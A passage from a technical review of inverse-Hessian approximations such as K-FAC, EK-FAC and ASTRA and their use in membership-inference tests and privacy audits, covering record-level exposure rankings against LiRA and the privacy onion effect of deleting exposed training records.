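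For one record, let a be the inputs to a layer and s the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights is saᵀ, so each entry of the layer's curvature matrix is an average of products of two inputs and two output gradients. K-FAC approximates each entry by averaging the product of the inputs and the product of the output gradients separately, then multiplying the two averages. If A is the average of aaᵀ and S the average of ssᵀ, the approximation is the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. Applying this inverse to a layer's gradient V, written as a matrix of the same shape as the weights, gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

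The table shows the saving for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or about 16.8 million weights.

| | Full curvature matrix | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 281 trillion | 34 million |
| Memory, at four bytes per entry | 1.1 million GB | 0.13 GB |
| Operations to invert, roughly | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Operations per record after that | 281 trillion | 137 billion |

A language model with 7 billion parameters has about as many weights as 417 of these layers. The K-FAC matrices would take up 56 GB, and each record would need about 57 trillion multiplications in addition to computing its gradient. A modern graphics card can do those multiplications in about a second.

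The approximation is exact only if products of a layer's inputs are uncorrelated with products of its output gradients. Suppose a layer has one input, a, and one output, whose gradient is s. For half the records a = 3 and s = 0.1, and for the other half a = 1 and s = 1. The correct value, the average of a²s², is 0.545. The approximation multiplies the average of a² by the average of s², which gives 2.525, about 4.6 times the correct value.

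Ignoring interactions between layers also distorts the score. In the two-weight network, ignoring them turns G into the identity matrix. If a record has an error of e, its self-influence is e² with G (and negligible damping) but 2e² with the identity. A chain of 30 such layers would inflate the score by a factor of 30. In a real network, this factor may differ between records, which could change how they rank.

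Some implementations apply damping by adding a constant to A and S separately instead of adding δ to their product, which can change how heavily the inverse weights different directions. For example, suppose the eigenvalues of A and S are 10 and 0 in one direction and both 0 in another. The product is zero in both directions, so adding a single δ to it would weight them equally. Adding 0.1 to each eigenvalue gives products of 1.01 and 0.01, so the inverse weights the second direction about 100 times as heavily as the first.

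*How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) uses K-FAC in a membership test, but not to compute an iHVP. It samples parameters around those of a trained model and uses an approximate Hessian to decide how far to spread the samples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, results with K-FAC did not differ significantly from results with a diagonal approximation, which ignores all interactions between parameters. A crude Hessian approximation may therefore be good enough for some membership tests, but this may not hold for iHVP scores, because an iHVP magnifies errors in flat directions in a way that sampling parameters does not.

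### EK-FAC

K-FAC's eigenvalues are the products of the eigenvalues of A and S, as *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) explains. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one in another pass over the data. In the one-input example, it replaces 2.525 with the correct 0.545.

Grosse and colleagues used this method in 2023 to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, according to *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026). To limit the number of gradients to compute, Grosse's team first filtered the training texts by word overlap with the query.

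The evidence on EK-FAC's accuracy is mixed. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues say that its estimates correlate only modestly with the results of retraining and tend to be worse on convolutional networks, where the method needs further assumptions. This is a concern for SIF because Cohen and Giryes attacked convolutional networks. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction on GPT-2-type language models and used plain K-FAC in their main experiments.

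They scaled every vector to the same length and compared only directions, to keep records with very large gradients from dominating. This is sensible for tracing influence, but it makes self-influence useless as a membership test, because a record compared with itself would always score 1, whether or not the model had trained on it.

### What errors in the inverse do to SIF and IHA

IHA needs an iHVP of accurate length and direction, and the earlier formulas show which errors do the most damage. Let P be any approximate inverse, and let d again be the displacement from the minimum at which SGD stopped. For a quadratic loss without weight decay,

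- for a member, I₁ + I₂ = 2(PHd)·(Pg) − (1/n)‖Pg‖²
- for a non-member, I₁ + I₂ = 2(PHd)·(Pg) + (1/n)‖Pg‖²

The sign still changes between members and non-members whatever the error in P, as long as the tester applies the same P to the record's gradient and to the gradient of the other records. K-FAC and EK-FAC meet this condition, but a solver that draws fresh random batches for each vector does not.

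The noise term is more sensitive to errors in P. If P is the exact inverse of H, PH is the identity and the noise is equally strong in every direction. If P instead treats part of a steep direction as flat, it greatly amplifies the noise there.

The table uses the two-parameter example again, with curvatures of 10 and 0.01 and no damping. The last two columns show the gap between a record's member and non-member IHA scores divided by the noise, as a share of the value that the exact inverse would give. The calculation leaves out the loss term.

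| Inverse used | Self-influence, A | Self-influence, B | IHA ratio kept, A | IHA ratio kept, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.9 | 9.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Flat curvature five times too high | 1.1 | 1.9 | 82% | Over 99% |
| Eigenvectors off by one degree | 3.2 | 10.2 | 9% | 6% |
| Identity (no curvature) | 9.0 | 1.1 | 3% | 0.4% |

A fivefold error in an eigenvalue greatly changes self-influence but hardly affects IHA. A one-degree error in the eigenvectors makes IHA nearly useless, even when the tilt is in the less harmful direction, as it is here. Damping with δ = 0.2 does not prevent this. It keeps 58% of record B's ratio with the correct eigenvectors but only 6% with the tilted ones.

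EK-FAC would therefore help SIF more than IHA, because it corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors. The two-parameter example is a harsh test because the curvatures differ so much, and nobody has measured the effect on a real network. An auditor could measure it with little compute by running IHA with EK-FAC on the small Purchase-100 model and comparing the results with the exact scores available for that model.

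### Using EK-FAC to speed up a solver

ASTRA, the method that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can correct the eigenvectors as well. It runs the same kind of iteration as LiSSA but multiplies each correction by the EK-FAC inverse:

u ← u + s·P(g − (G + δI)u).

Here s is the step size and P is the damped EK-FAC inverse. If the iteration starts from zero with s = 1, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer. Later steps use products with G itself, so they move towards the true solution even where EK-FAC is wrong. P already corrects for most of the difference between steep and flat directions, so the iteration converges at a similar rate in all of them.

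Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, whereas LiSSA can take thousands. A step size of 0.01 worked in all four settings where they compared the two solvers. They measured accuracy with the LDS, which shows how well a method predicts the effects of retraining. ASTRA scored about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging its estimates over several models trained with different random seeds often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

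An auditor would get less from ASTRA than these figures suggest. Averaging over seeds means training more copies of the model, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to use an iHVP. Someone tracing one output can compute a single iHVP and compare it with every training gradient, but a membership test needs a separate iHVP for every record. ASTRA takes a few hundred steps for each iHVP, so the total computation soon becomes large, whereas EK-FAC alone does most of its computation once per model.

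### Compressed gradients and forward passes

Another approach shortens the gradients before the inversion. Random projection mixes all the parameters into a smaller number of coordinates, while principal component analysis finds the directions in which gradients vary most. Zhang and Amiri keep a random subset of the gradient's entries, which avoids storing a projection matrix. When they searched for flipped labels, this worked about as well as the other two methods. On one paraphrase dataset, its AUC was 0.825, compared with 0.823 for random projection, 0.833 for principal component analysis and 0.832 without compression.

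Finding wrong labels depends largely on the errors, which remain in the compressed gradient. A membership test that relies on geometry would lose more from compression. If the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, compressed self-influence cannot exceed the full value, because it estimates how far the model could adapt to the record using only some directions. In linear regression, keeping a subset of the features lowers the leverage from h to a smaller h_r. The ratio of a record's member score to its non-member score then becomes (1 − h)²(1 − h_r), so heavy compression, like heavy damping, removes most of self-influence's small advantage over the loss.

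Compression can also change how records rank. Suppose we reduce the two-parameter example to one coordinate that weights both parameters equally. Its curvature is 5.005, and the flat direction disappears. Record A now scores 0.96 and record B scores 0.17, whereas B scored higher before compression.

Other methods try to avoid backpropagation, which can take far more memory than running the model forward. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 12 times as much for a language model with 13 billion parameters. It moves the parameters slightly in random directions, records how the loss changes, and combines the changes into an estimate of the gradient. It then finds an iHVP by using the same kind of estimate to solve an optimisation problem.

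ZOIF selects useful training data, and its shortcuts suit that task. It computes one iHVP for a whole set of validation examples, then scores each candidate by the change in its loss along that direction. Self-influence would need a separate iHVP for each record. Estimating one record's gradient from random directions is also very noisy. With 100 directions and 7 billion parameters, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients would be only about 0.0001. ZOIF also limits the length of the iHVP for numerical stability, but IHA relies on that length to separate members from non-members.

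*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* uses ordinary gradient steps to simulate each training record's effect in advance, so that later queries need only forward passes. A membership test would have to repeat the simulation for every record it checked. The results also show that a good LDS is weak evidence about individual records. On a small MNIST network, the method's LDS was 0.49, but its correlation with the effect of removing single records was only 0.022, and none of the other methods compared had a higher correlation.

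### Are influence estimates reliable in deep networks?

Basu and colleagues argued in 2021 that influence functions cannot be trusted in deep learning, because the approximation behind them breaks down when the loss is far from convex. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 with the finding mentioned earlier, that the estimates match a local adjustment of the trained network better than they match retraining. This adjustment, called the proximal Bregman response function, is the set of parameters that minimises

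(average change from the current predictions) + εL(z, θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

The first term measures the change in predictions with a Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its linear approximation at the current outputs. The other two terms appeared in the discussion of damping. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the influence score for this quantity uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, so that matrix is the correct curvature here and not just a convenient substitute for the Hessian.

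The reply supports SIF more than IHA. SIF only needs a score that differs between members and non-members, whether or not it predicts retraining. The response function is well defined for both kinds of record and describes the trained model itself, but its definition doesn't ensure that members score lower.

IHA, in contrast, uses iHVPs to locate two actual minima, one with the record and one without it. If the network is not near a minimum, or if removing a record would send training to a different one, the derivation does not hold, even if the match with the response function is good. Better solvers do not solve this problem, because they only compute the same local quantity more accurately.

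### Membership tests on large language models

The closest thing to an inverse-Hessian membership test on a large language model is a detector for malicious prompts. Quinzan and colleagues compute the length of the iHVP for the code a model writes in response to each prompt, average it over a batch of prompts, and check whether the batch differs from harmless ones. On three code models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the detector reached an AUC of up to 0.98 when a moderate or large share of the prompts was malicious.

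They simplified K-FAC further by using only some of the weights and keeping only the smaller of the two matrices for each layer. Because the developers had not published the training data, they estimated the curvature from a public collection of code. A tester could use the same software to compute a score like SIF's. The experiment shows the calculation is feasible at this size, but its target was an unusual piece of code rather than a training record.

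IHA would be much harder to run on pretraining data. A sample of text may be enough to estimate curvature, but IHA also needs the summed gradient of all the other training records, in which the evidence about one record is tiny. Computing that sum takes about as much computation as one pass of training, and developers often make only about one pass over most of their data. Fine-tuning is a more realistic setting because the dataset is smaller and the auditor is more likely to have all of it.

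Recent gradient-based tests for language models leave out the inverse Hessian. In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute eight features of a text's gradient in each part of the model, including its average size and how concentrated it is in a few entries. They then train a small classifier on labelled examples to recognise members. On models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, the classifier's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.99 on four datasets. Processing one text took about a second on a 7-billion-parameter model.

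These AUCs probably overstate how well the test detects membership. In WikiMIA, one of the four datasets, the members date from before 2017 and the non-members from after 2023, so a classifier can learn differences between older and newer text. On web pages from MIMIR, a benchmark whose members and non-members come from the same source, the AUC was only 0.57 to 0.59. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on either WikiMIA or a dataset of scientific papers and tested it on the other, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.68.

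*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher figures, with AUCs from 0.90 to 0.9998 on fine-tuned models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The method takes one gradient step that raises the loss on a record, then measures how the model's outputs and internal activations change. To first order, the loss rises by the step size times g·g, which is self-influence with the identity in place of the inverse Hessian. This rise hardly differed between members and non-members, averaging 0.302 and 0.300 on a normalised scale in one experiment. Most of the method's success came from other features. The non-members were facts from after the model's training or questions with false answers, so the classifier may have detected unfamiliar or false statements instead of membership.

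A test without gradients can also do well on fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the fine-tuned model with its pretrained version at the words the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. The test caught 83% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% when fine-tuning changed all of GPT-2's parameters, but only 1.5% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. LoRA would make the Hessian much smaller and greatly reduce the compute needed for an iHVP, but this result suggests that it may also leave little membership signal to find.

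*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter benchmark, using models whose developers published the training data. It matches members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier that saw only the words, without the model, scored an AUC of 0.50, so the words alone revealed almost nothing about membership. The best of 18 membership tests reached 0.68. None of the 18 used gradients, because Shi and colleagues assumed that the tester could not see them, so the benchmark has not yet covered gradient-based methods or inverse-Hessian scores.

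## Does a high score show which training records are most exposed?

Among records that an auditor already knows to be members, those with the highest self-influence tend to be the easiest for an attacker to detect. Yet low self-influence is evidence that a record is a member. Both can be true because training on a record lowers its score, but the differences between records can be much larger than that drop.

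The table shows this for two records in a linear regression, using the earlier formulas.

| | Typical record | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage h | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Residual if the model did not train on it | 0.5 | 2 |
| Self-influence as a member | 0.023 | 1.02 |
| Self-influence as a non-member | 0.026 | 2.00 |
| Drop in its loss from training on it | 0.024 | 1.44 |

Each record scores lower as a member than as a non-member. But the outlier's score as a member is about 40 times the typical record's score as a non-member. A test with one threshold for all records must therefore either miss the outlier or flag typical non-members.

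### What makes a record exposed

Dorseuil and colleagues measure exposure by the loss gap, which is the loss on a record when the model trains without it minus the loss when the model trains with it. In the Gaussian linear model described earlier, the average gap for a fixed record is, to first order,

2ε²h̄/(n − p).

Here n is the number of training records and p the number of parameters. The error ε is the distance between the record's target and the value the true relationship gives for its features x. The population leverage h̄ is x·Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the population covariance matrix of the features. It measures how far the record's features lie from the centre, relative to the population's spread. The average of h̄ over the population is p. The ordinary leverage h depends on the training set, but it is close to h̄/(n − p) when h̄ is much smaller than n − p.

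With 10,000 records and 100 parameters, a record with h̄ = 100 and ε = 1 has an expected gap of 0.02. If its features were twice as far from the centre (h̄ = 400) and its target three times as far from the true relationship (ε = 3), the gap would be 36 times as large, or 0.73.

A large gap makes a record easy to detect only if the gap stands out from the variation caused by the other training records, as it does in this model. Without the record, its residual has a mean of ε and a standard deviation of about σ√h, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the targets. Training on the record moves the residual by about hε, so the two cases are |ε|√h/σ standard deviations apart. The square of this number is the expected gap divided by 2σ², so ranking records by their gap also ranks them by how easy they are to detect. For a record with ε = σ and h = 0.01, a model trained with the record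 has a smaller residual on it than a model trained without it only 53% of the time. With ε = 3σ and h = 0.1, the figure is 75%.

An earlier version of the work, *Generalized Leverage Score for Scalable Assessment of Privacy Vulnerability*, averaged over the noise in every target, including the record's own, so exposure depended on leverage alone. The current version keeps the record's own target fixed, so a mislabelled record counts as more exposed than a correctly labelled one with the same features.

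### Estimating the gap from one model

An auditor with a single trained model does not know ε or h̄, but can compute a member's residual e and leverage h. These give the influence estimate, 2e²h, and the Newton-step estimate, 2e²h/(1 − h), both introduced earlier.

For the earlier record with h = 0.2 and a training residual of 0.8, the two estimates are 0.256 and 0.32, and the true gap is 0.36. In linear regression the Newton step finds the correct leave-one-out parameters, but its estimate of 0.32 is still 0.04 too low because it assumes the loss rises at a constant rate between the two sets of parameters, when the rate actually increases.

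Both estimates get worse as leverage rises.

| Leverage h | Influence estimate ÷ true gap | Newton-step estimate ÷ true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 71.1% | 88.9% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 18.2% |

The influence estimate underestimates the gap by a larger proportion as leverage grows, so it can rank records in the wrong order. A record with h = 0.5 and a residual of 0.5 gets a slightly lower estimate than the record above (0.25 against 0.256), although its true gap is about twice as large (0.75 against 0.36). The Newton step ranks them correctly, with estimates of 0.5 for this record and 0.32 for the one above.

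Rubinstein and Hopkins saw the same error when they added mislabelled photographs to the training set of a logistic regression that separates trucks from cars. Correcting the estimates by 1/(1 − h) brought them much closer to the true effect of removing those photographs. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) also observes that influence functions seem to capture the pattern of a change but often miss its size.

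### Testing the ranking against LiRA

For deep networks, Dorseuil and colleagues apply these formulas only to the last layer and hold the features from the earlier layers fixed. This makes the Hessian small enough to handle directly in most cases, but the score leaves out whatever the earlier layers learned from the record.

They tested the scores in eight settings covering images, text and tables of numbers. In each, they trained 200 reference models and 16 target models on random halves of the data. They ranked records by LiRA's success rate, the share of reference models for which LiRA correctly guesses whether the model trained on the record. They then calculated each score from one target model and checked what share of the 1% of members most exposed to LiRA ranked in the top 5% by that score. A random ranking would put 5% of them there.

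| Setting | Loss | Gradient length | Influence | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Blood-cell images, last layer only | 74.3% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| California house prices, ridge regression | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.3% |
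| Building energy use, neural network | 12.5% | 14.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Film reviews, BERT fully fine-tuned | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Film reviews, BERT linear probe | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 8.2% |

The influence and Newton-step scores beat the loss in seven of the eight settings, but the advantage is clear only in the first four rows. The leads on ridge regression and fully fine-tuned BERT are about one percentage point or less, well within the variation between target models. The energy dataset is so small that its top 1% contains only a few records. The Newton step hardly improves on the influence estimate in any setting, probably because few records have high leverage in these last layers.

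The exception is the BERT linear probe, a new last layer trained on top of a frozen language model. Dorseuil and colleagues suspect this model learned very little, since its training loss barely fell. The last-layer restriction cannot explain the exception, because the last layer was the only part they trained.

Ridge regression also fits the theory closely, yet the scores found only 13% of LiRA's top records there. Noise in LiRA's own ranking may explain much of this. Even when LiRA does no better than chance on a record, its success rate over 200 models varies randomly by about 3.5 percentage points. When few records are truly exposed, many in LiRA's top 1% are there by luck. The scores did better on the most extreme records in the ridge regression. Of LiRA's top 0.1%, the influence estimate placed 38% in its own top 0.1%, while the loss placed only 6%.

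Even where the scores work well, they give a rough shortlist. On CIFAR-10, the top 5% is 1,250 images and includes about 157 of the 250 most exposed according to LiRA. With a shortlist of 250 images, ranking by the Newton step captures only 26% of those 250, and ranking by the loss captures 17%.

The ranking also works for records outside the training set, so a developer could screen a record before adding it. For non-members, Dorseuil and colleagues reverse the Newton-step correction and divide by one plus the leverage term instead. This version found 78.8% of the most exposed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 74.6% for the loss. Both figures are higher than for members, perhaps because training has not reduced the loss on the unusual images.

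All these comparisons treat LiRA's results as the truth. Jälkö and colleagues show that reference models trained on random halves of one dataset vary less than models trained on fresh data would, because their training sets overlap. If the choice of training data were the only source of randomness, the overlap would halve the variance and make the member and non-member cases look 41% further apart. A record with a true AUC of 69% would then appear to have one of 76%. The overlap doesn't reduce the randomness of training itself, so the inflation may differ between records and change their ranking.

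### Scoring the whole network

Dorseuil and colleagues also calculated self-influence over all the parameters of two networks, using conjugate gradients. The solver converged only with a damping term of δ = 10. On the CIFAR-10 network, scoring one target model took 2.2 hours, compared with 30 seconds for the last layer. The table shows how many of the records in LiRA's top 1% were also in each score's top 1%.

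| Network | Loss | Full-network influence | Last-layer influence | Last-layer Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.3% | 14.9% | 24.5% | 25.6% |
| California house prices | 22.6% | 24.6% | 46.5% | 45.8% |

The full-network score did much worse than the last-layer scores and no better than the loss on CIFAR-10. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that the last layer may help by filtering for the most informative features, or that influence functions are fragile in deep networks.

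They acknowledge that damping could also be responsible. The damping value of 10 is 20 to 50 times what Suri and colleagues used for IHA, and damping this heavy can reduce the score to little more than the squared length of the gradient. A full-network score with less damping might rank records better, but this experiment could not test this possibility because the solver did not converge.

### When the ranking fails

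The scores did worse than the loss on a larger model, a ResNet-50 trained on a hundred classes of ImageNet. The loss found 22.1% of LiRA's top records, the influence estimate 18.6% and the Newton step 18.3%. The gap is smaller than the variation between target models, but the scores clearly lost the advantage they had on CIFAR-100.

Dorseuil and colleagues give three possible explanations. First, some of these models fitted up to 99% of their training images, and LiRA's average success rate was 83%, the highest of any dataset they tried. The remaining training loss is then a poor measure of how hard an image was to learn. Second, leverage ranked the images almost exactly as the loss did, so it added little information. Third, they used K-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian because the last layer has about 200,000 weights and its full Hessian would take up roughly 170 GB.

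The linear formulas show how serious the first problem can be. Suppose a record has a leverage of 0.99 and a leave-one-out residual of 1. Training reduces its residual to 0.01, so its loss falls by almost 1, but its influence estimate is only 0.0002 and its Newton-step estimate only 0.02. The record with h = 0.2 had much higher estimates, 0.256 and 0.32, even though its loss fell by only 0.36. So in a model that fits its training data almost perfectly, a very exposed record can have a very low score. Running K-FAC on the CIFAR-100 model, where exact last-layer scores are available, would show whether the approximation also contributes.

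The ranking matches LiRA better than it matches RMIA or an older attack by Shokri and colleagues, especially in regression. RMIA compares the record with other records, so it depends on what happens when another record replaces it rather than when it is removed. The older attack trains a classifier on the model's outputs. The scores still predict which records are vulnerable to RMIA better than the loss does. A ranking based on LiRA may also cover most of the risk from similar attacks. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, found that LiRA missed only about 7% of the records vulnerable to RMIA or another attack that uses reference models.

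### Other ways to measure exposure

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define a record's memorization score as the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. If a mislabelled photo gets its assigned label 95% of the time when it is in the training data and 5% of the time when it isn't, its score is 0.9. They also describe this as self-influence, but it is based on correct predictions instead of loss. A record that the model always classifies correctly, with or without training on it, scores zero even if training on it makes the model noticeably more confident.

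Measuring memorization directly for 50,000 records would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang reduced this to 4,000 for CIFAR-100 by training each model on a random 70% of the data and using it to score every record. They also tried training only the last layer on fixed features from a network already trained on all the images. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed features already placed memorized images close to others of the same class.

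Given that result, last-layer scores probably underestimate the true loss gap badly in deep networks, because they estimate what would happen if the features stayed fixed. They can still rank records usefully if the images that remain unusual in the last layer also had a large effect on the earlier layers, and the CIFAR-100 results suggest this is partly true.

Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, define leave-one-out distinguishability as the statistical distance between the distributions of a model's predictions when it is trained with and without a record. Comparing only the averages of the two distributions gives memorization or influence, depending on which output one measures. The full distance also reflects their spread. This matters because a drop of 0.36 in loss is easy to detect if the loss normally varies by 0.1 between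 training runs, but hard to detect if it varies by 1. Self-influence includes no estimate of that spread.

To avoid retraining, Ye and colleagues approximate a neural network with a Gaussian process, for which they can calculate the distributions directly. In one experiment, this took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 100 hours. The Gaussian process estimates matched leave-one-out retraining better than influence functions did. The Gaussian process represents very wide networks, and the retraining experiment used fully connected networks, so the method may not work as well for other architectures.

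A developer who can save information during training can use a simpler method. Pollock and colleagues save the loss on every training record after each pass through the data, then calculate the interquartile range of each record's losses. Unusual records tend to have a wide range because the model takes longer to learn them. On CIFAR-10, 92% of the 250 images with the widest ranges were vulnerable to LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with about 10% of all training images. Dorseuil and colleagues did not include this method among their baselines, and their results are not directly comparable because they looked for LiRA's top 1%. The method needs no Hessian, so an inverse-Hessian score is most useful to someone who has only the finished model.

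### What an auditor can do with a ranking

A shortlist saves time when a test needs a lot of computation for each record. At 85 seconds per record, IHA with conjugate gradients would need about 25 days for 25,000 records, but only 30 hours for the top 5%. A shortlist does not make LiRA much faster, because LiRA uses the same reference models for every record.

The auditor can also inspect the shortlisted records. Some may have wrong labels that the developer can correct, and one group of people may be overrepresented. If the risk looks too high, Pollock and colleagues suggest stronger regularization, a smaller model or training with differential privacy. The ranking alone cannot establish how high the risk is, because some records will rank in the top 1% even if the model leaks almost nothing.

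### Why deleting the top records exposes others

Deleting the most exposed records reduces overall exposure much less than one would expect. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, used LiRA to find the 5,000 most exposed of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, deleted them, trained new models and attacked the remaining 45,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA had originally caught 1.5% of all members but only 0.1% of the members that would be kept. After the deletion, it caught 0.6% of the remaining members.

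Carlini and colleagues think this happened because the deleted images had made similar ones less exposed. For ten images that became much more exposed, deleting just 25 carefully chosen images for each one produced more than half of the increase. Measurement noise could not explain the result, because they used 200,000 models and got almost identical rankings from each half. The smaller training set could not explain it either, since deleting 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before.

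Leverage explains how this can happen in linear regression. Suppose two records have identical features that are orthogonal to those of every other record. Each has a leverage of 0.5, because the two records alone determine the model's prediction for those features, in equal parts. If the developer deletes one, the other's leverage rises to 1 and the model fits it exactly. Deleting a record never reduces the leverage of those that remain.

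Other measures of a record's importance show a similar effect. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) reports that deleting the 10,000 most important CIFAR-10 images raised the importance scores of 99% of the rest.

People who are safe at the time of an audit may therefore become exposed when others withdraw their data. An attacker could request deletions to expose a particular person. Carlini and colleagues deleted 25 chosen images for each of ten images that LiRA could barely detect, which raised LiRA's average success rate on those ten from 51% to 57%. A developer who deletes records should retrain the model and repeat the audit.

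Deletion can also make the model less accurate. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images with the highest memorization scores, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number at random. Differential privacy also usually reduces accuracy, but it limits the effect of every record, including those that would become outliers after a deletion.
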